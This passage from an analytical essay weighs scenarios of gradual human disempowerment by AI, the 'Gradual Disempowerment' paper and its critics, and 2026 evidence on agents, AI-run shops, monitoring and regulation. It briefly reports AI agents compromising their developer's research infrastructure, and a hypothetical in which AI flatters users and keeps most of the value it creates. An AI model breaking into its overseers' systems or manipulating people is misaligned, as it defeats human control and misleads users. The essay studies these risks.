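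Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. An informal sample of one profession cannot support an estimate for humanity as a whole, and people who say that humanity deserves replacing may not act on it.

A related argument became public on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described an industry debate over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Mills wrote that some people at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against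 losing "agency and control".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

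Castro separates whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work, analysis and decision-making. The leaders all publicly oppose machine government. The dispute is still relevant to Critch's production web, where control passes to machines through ordinary delegation at work and no one ever votes to be governed by them. It is not evidence of successionism in Critch's sense, because nobody in these reports argued for human extinction.

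### From companies to whole societies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same worry to society as a whole. It defines gradual disempowerment as the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them, without a sudden takeover. The paper calls a system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and makes six claims. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today, though nothing guarantees that they will stay so. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human labor and thought. If AI supplies the labor and thought instead, both kinds of control weaken. Wherever a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Misalignment in one system spreads to the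 others, for instance when companies turn wealth into political influence. If all of them become misaligned enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to stay alive.

Implicit alignment is the most original part of this argument. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate them and keep them fairly content, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less.

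"Gradual Disempowerment" also distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy, as in Christiano's savings example. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because markets stop supplying what they need. Growth could hide relative disempowerment for a long time. The production web story ends in absolute disempowerment, but most of the critics are not persuaded that the first leads to the second.

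Critch's stories are mainly about companies and hardly involve culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideologies have always had a natural limit, since a movement that ruins its followers runs out of people to spread it. AI that can create and spread ideas by itself removes that limit. They also explain government failure differently. In v.1c, rivalry between countries stops regulators from acting, whereas in their account the state gradually loses its incentive to act for citizens at all. Taxing AI to support everyone is a sensible remedy, but it can make things worse because people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The state's lost incentive weakens Shulman's expectation that governments would step in, but only for harms that spare their leaders, since a president with an honest adviser still has every reason to prevent their own death.

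Kulveit and colleagues leave out the closed loop of named industries, the control loop behind a RAAP, and anything like Critch's month-by-month plots. They describe pressures that could push in a bad direction but seldom estimate how strong those pressures are. One reader asked for a "simple caricature scenario" with plausible steps in which the humans starve and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician ends up in charge. Critics can at least dispute specific steps in Critch's stories.

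*Gradual Disempowerment* credits Critch, but not for his 2021 post. Its related work section cites Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, Critch's 2024 estimates, and ARCHES, which shares a co-author, David Krueger, with *Gradual Disempowerment*. The section also quotes most of the four steps from *TASRA* and says that this risk "matches ours". Readers who follow the citations will therefore find the 2023 version of the production web but miss the argument that followed the original. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt linked to Kosoy's and Christiano's comments from that argument and said they applied here too.

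### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios leave out what people do when a technology threatens them. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. The professionals who now stand to lose their jobs may be better at organizing than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he doubts that any loss of influence would be uniform or global.

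He calls one possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect transformative AI. It could happen before such AI exists. If enough people act on the expectation, they may delay or prevent the AI they expected.

This is a fair complaint about how smoothly the scenarios unfold, and it also applies to the production web, where citizens ask for a shutdown only once a shutdown would mean civil war. But it is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. Jedlička himself concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. Differences between countries might leave some societies intact, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies will be the ones whose people have given up the most. Resistance has to overcome the advantage of whoever automates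 anyway, and Jedlička does not estimate the strength of either. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before an upheaval interrupts it.

### Where the owners' control goes

Christiano had asked in 2021 when an aligned company would start using its resources against its owners' interests. Greenblatt raised much the same question in response to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that if developers can align each AI with one person at little extra cost, people with power can have AI representatives guard it for them, and anyone about to lose power can ask an AI what is happening. They need not coordinate, since self-interest should be enough to keep some humans in charge. Greenblatt worried more about misaligned AI and about people using AI to seize power. He estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world output, and less after rapid growth,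 so whoever was in charge could easily keep the rest alive. Another participant replied that food is a low standard, and that living as comfortably as today would cost far more.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, considers where income would go. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on. If they earn more than that, governments can tax it. Most people might still lose nearly everything, because few own much capital, but the owners would not. Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He guesses that each of those outcomes is about ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered even though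 AI is aligned.

Several of the paper's authors replied, and their answers differed. Kulveit denied that the people at the top are really in control even now. He expects companies and governments to align AI with the institution, whose interests can differ from those of the people who nominally run it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the name of a king who has no real say in how it is spent. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded one and drove out another, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened. If that is the model, the transfer of power looks more like a takeover than a drift. Kulveit's example does not answer Davidson's question of why officials would not see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals.

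A second answer rests on the alignment tax, the extra cost of using an AI that faithfully serves someone. One of the paper's authors argued that a group that stops to let humans make informed decisions will lose to a group that lets its AI decide everything, and that proving an AI is reliable may stay expensive even after researchers know how to align it. In his exchange with Davidson, an author also imagined leaders accepting a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI inherits everything. That author added that even rivals who want to cooperate have no obviously right way to divide the gains, which is the bargaining failure Critch describes.

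Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who was not among the authors, challenged Christiano's reasoning most directly. He argued that people want contradictory things. Someone may want to survive but also not want to cause trouble or question a cherished belief. An AI that respects the second wish may be following that person's preferences as well as anyone could, so its owner's death would not prove that it was misaligned. Byrnes was undecided, because developers might build AI that gives more weight to wishes people would endorse on reflection. His argument works better for slow and deniable harms than for an oxygen shortage, where the two wishes are easy to rank.

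Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI developers in several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms selling products based on their models. The AI does not seek power, but it keeps more than 99% of the value it creates for its own purposes. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, successionism spreads because it excuses what people are already doing, and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. He found this scenario coherent and more persuasive than he had expected, but the AI in it is misaligned. When he tried again with aligned AI, he had to assume that companies stop offering truthful systems and believe their own excuses. He did not think that was very likely.

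None of these replies resolves Christiano's question. Under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a 2025 post about the paper, a commenter could not tell whether the authors doubted that everyone would get an AI aligned to them or expected disempowerment even if everyone did. Their strongest argument is the alignment tax, where the disagreement is at least definite. Greenblatt thinks owners would pay the tax once, and he understands his opponent to think they would pay it forever. If serving its owners costs a company half its wealth once and it then grows as fast as its rivals, it keeps half its original share indefinitely. A permanent cost would ruin the company only if it were large. While rivals grow 10,000-fold, a company whose growth rate is 1% lower than theirs loses only about 9% of its share, far less than one that grows half as fast.

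## Which steps of the story have happened

Critch's 2021 stories have no dates, so a step that has not happened by December 2026 is not evidence against them. If ordinary automation would have produced a step anyway, its happening is only weak evidence for the stories. The early steps of the production web look much like the past two centuries, in which machines have replaced workers while people have kept control of the economy.

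### Coding before management

Inside the companies that build AI, events have followed v.1b, where software takes over engineering before management. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's research depends on coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choices of tasks may explain part of the rise.

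The agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment. Even so, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This resembles what happens in v.1b, where engineers automate their own jobs, though the trade in the survey was hypothetical.

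Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a different measure, the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though the ratings come partly from Claude itself. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

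Both v.1a and v.1b include a feedback loop in which the software helps improve itself. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. If the estimate is right, AI differs from most earlier automation in this respect. Power looms did not help design better looms, for example, though computers have long helped engineers design computers.

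Ride-hailing and delivery apps automated the management of drivers before the recent coding agents appeared. Davis (2026), a professor of business and sociology, points out in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* that these apps hire, evaluate, pay and dismiss drivers by algorithm. DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers, or about 340 drivers per employee. But the apps did not replace the executives, and Davis treats companies with no employees as still to come.

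Critch wrote v.1a and v.1b to show that the order of automation doesn't matter, so the order is a weak test of his theory. A better test is whether automation spreads from engineering to management.

### A café and a shop with AI managers

The startup Andon Labs has tested whether an AI agent can run a whole business. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini model, in charge. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona had a budget of $21,000 and was told to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details. People prepared and served the food, and Mona sent them instructions through a workplace messaging app.

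Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at daily operations. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought canned tomatoes that no dish used and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon employee attributed the mistakes to earlier orders dropping out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still unprofitable and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

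Andon also gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent based on Claude, which leased a shop in San Francisco, haggled with suppliers and hired staff (*World's first AI store manager*, 2026). In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, 2026). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

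Neither trial included a comparable business with a human manager, and new cafés run by people often fail too, so nobody can tell how much of the loss the AI caused. But companies in v.1a adopt management software because its decisions are more profitable, and these trials give a business owner no such reason to hand over control.

### Pressure to adopt

In the stories, companies that refuse to automate fall behind. A reviewer objected that *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* assumes a significant part of the economy "always can and does make the most efficient change". If the reviewer is right, adoption should be patchy, and companies that hold back should survive.

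AI adoption is uneven. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use it more. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the Census figure had reached a quarter of all businesses and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. These figures are hard to compare with older ones because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" in November 2025 and began asking about its use in any business function.

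The survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed summarizes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares these expectations with actual use. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI, and in the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% did. If rivals were forcing companies to automate against their wishes, adoption would probably have run well ahead of plans, and it did not. Adoption figures also overstate progress toward Critch's scenario, because a company counts as a user long before it lets software make its decisions.

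The benefits are patchy too. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A company without AI could survive its disadvantage for a long time if AI gives its rivals only a one-time gain.

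The reviewer's objection therefore holds for most of the economy so far, but it is less convincing for AI developers, where adoption has gone much further. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices. Critch's scenario also requires only part of the economy to automate fully, provided that part can supply itself. But AI use is highest in knowledge-intensive industries, and the production web depends on mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing. Adoption has been slow and led by large firms and a few industries, as one would also expect with an ordinary new technology.

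### Trade between machines

Critch expects companies to trade mainly with one another once they are mostly automated. Algorithms have traded with one another in financial markets for years, and the flash crash of 2010 showed that this can go wrong. But the owners of these algorithms still collect the profits and can switch the algorithms off, so trade between machines does not by itself lead toward a production web.

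Elsewhere, agents mostly buy from businesses that people run, as Mona does from its wholesalers. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can buy things through accounts the user connects, but they still spend that person's money on that person's behalf. Agents can also be poor negotiators. According to Slashdot, a vending machine with hardware and software from Andon went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its AI into giving away the entire stock.

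Trade between the agents of different organizations is at an early stage. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, write that agents are starting to interact across organizations and sometimes with unknown parties on the open internet. They distinguish three settings:

- One organization governs all the agents and can change or stop any of them.
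- Several organizations deploy agents under shared rules, and none controls the whole system.
- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

In the second and third settings, failures can arise outside the reach of any single organization's controls. This is close to Critch's point that fixing one company may not stop a process involving many. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents may communicate in ways people can no longer follow, which would have much the same effect as the missing paper trail in v.1a. Their report is a framework for managing such risks and does not measure how much agents trade with each other. A useful measurement would separate deals between machines from purchases an agent makes for a person, since only the former could support a closed loop.

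### Shrinking oversight

In Critch's story, company boards gradually give up their check-ins. At Anthropic, software already does most of the checking. The company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people, or about one in 2,000. Banks filter card payments for fraud in a similar way, so the ratio alone is little help in judging whether people are losing control. But human control does then depend on how well the monitors select cases.

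In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Review shrinks here, as it does with Critch's boards, but the schedule depends on the number of patients rather than the speed of competitors. If a weekly sample turns up serious errors, the test will be whether the pilot restores full review, which Critch's boards feel unable to do.

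The closest match to those boards is among the AI developers. In September OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research, and at the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for coordination to slow frontier development, and Anthropic expects its own figures to change if that happens. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have bound it even if its rivals carried on, and the Center for AI Safety held that decision against it in November. Dropping those commitments while Amodei asks for a coordinated slowdown puts Anthropic very close to the position of Critch's boards. Companies seldom ask for their own industry to slow down, so ordinary automation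 does not explain this step as easily as it explains the earlier ones. A skeptic could still answer that a company gives up nothing by making such calls until someone accepts them.

OpenAI's conduct in the same year is evidence to the contrary. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then kept reinforcement-learning training paused for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

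So a leading developer can slow down alone without immediately losing its place. This supports Christiano's view that companies have strong reasons to fix misalignment, but it also fits Critch's view. He expected companies to demand enough reliability to protect their own competitive position, and agents that break into their developer's systems threaten that position. The delays were also short. A company that accepted a long delay to prevent harm falling mainly on outsiders would be stronger evidence against Critch.

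### Rules that tighten and rules that loosen

In v.1c, competition between countries loosens the rules, but US states have recently tightened theirs. California's law on large AI developers, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. However, these laws regulate the developers of powerful models, while v.1c is about companies that use such models to run themselves.

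The competition between states that matters for those companies is much older than AI. Davis explains that an American business can incorporate in any state, so states compete to offer friendly laws, and Delaware gets around a quarter of its budget from incorporation fees. He cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that this competition, together with the ease of moving a company, makes it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate companies under algorithmic control. Davis is more hopeful, and thinks corporate law could require companies to disclose their owners and directors and could bar non-human entities from being proprietors. The mechanism in v.1c therefore exists, but no automated company has yet used it to escape a state that was trying to shut it down.

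National and international agreements are weaker than the state laws. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose cooperation matters most to Shulman's argument that governments would step in, did not sign the Paris Call.

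This does not yet show that the mechanism Shulman described has failed, because it depends on a kind of warning from AI advisers that no government has received. Slow, partly voluntary regulation of a profitable new industry is also fairly normal. It would count against him if leaders received a clear warning and still could not act, because rival countries would not stop or because too many of their own citizens depended on the companies.

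### Competition for resources and the closed loop

In Critch's stories, automated industry eventually uses up things that people need. AI has begun to compete with consumers for some scarce goods, though not for anything they need to survive. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory-chip capacity. Android Authority reported in December that IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026. IDC also forecasts that sales of phones priced under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. The poorest buyers lose most, as Kulveit and colleagues feared when they wrote of AI systems outbidding people for resources.

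Data centers' electricity use is also rising quickly. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projects about 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

In both markets, however, the bidders are companies spending their investors' money and hoping to sell services to people. Demand would fall if customers stopped paying or investors stopped funding them. Any popular product that needed the same chips and power would raise prices in the same way. The shortages would support the closed-loop step only if the extra demand came from automated companies buying to supply one another, and continued after human customers had left.

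No group of automated companies yet supplies itself with materials, energy, buildings and machines, and none can do without human workers and customers. There is also no sign that boards have lost the power to shut down their own companies, that governments are unable to close automated facilities, or that machine industry is exhausting farmland, drinking water or oxygen. Even the largest AI developers depend on outsiders for basic inputs. The International Energy Agency lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on data-center growth, and expects some planned projects will never be built.
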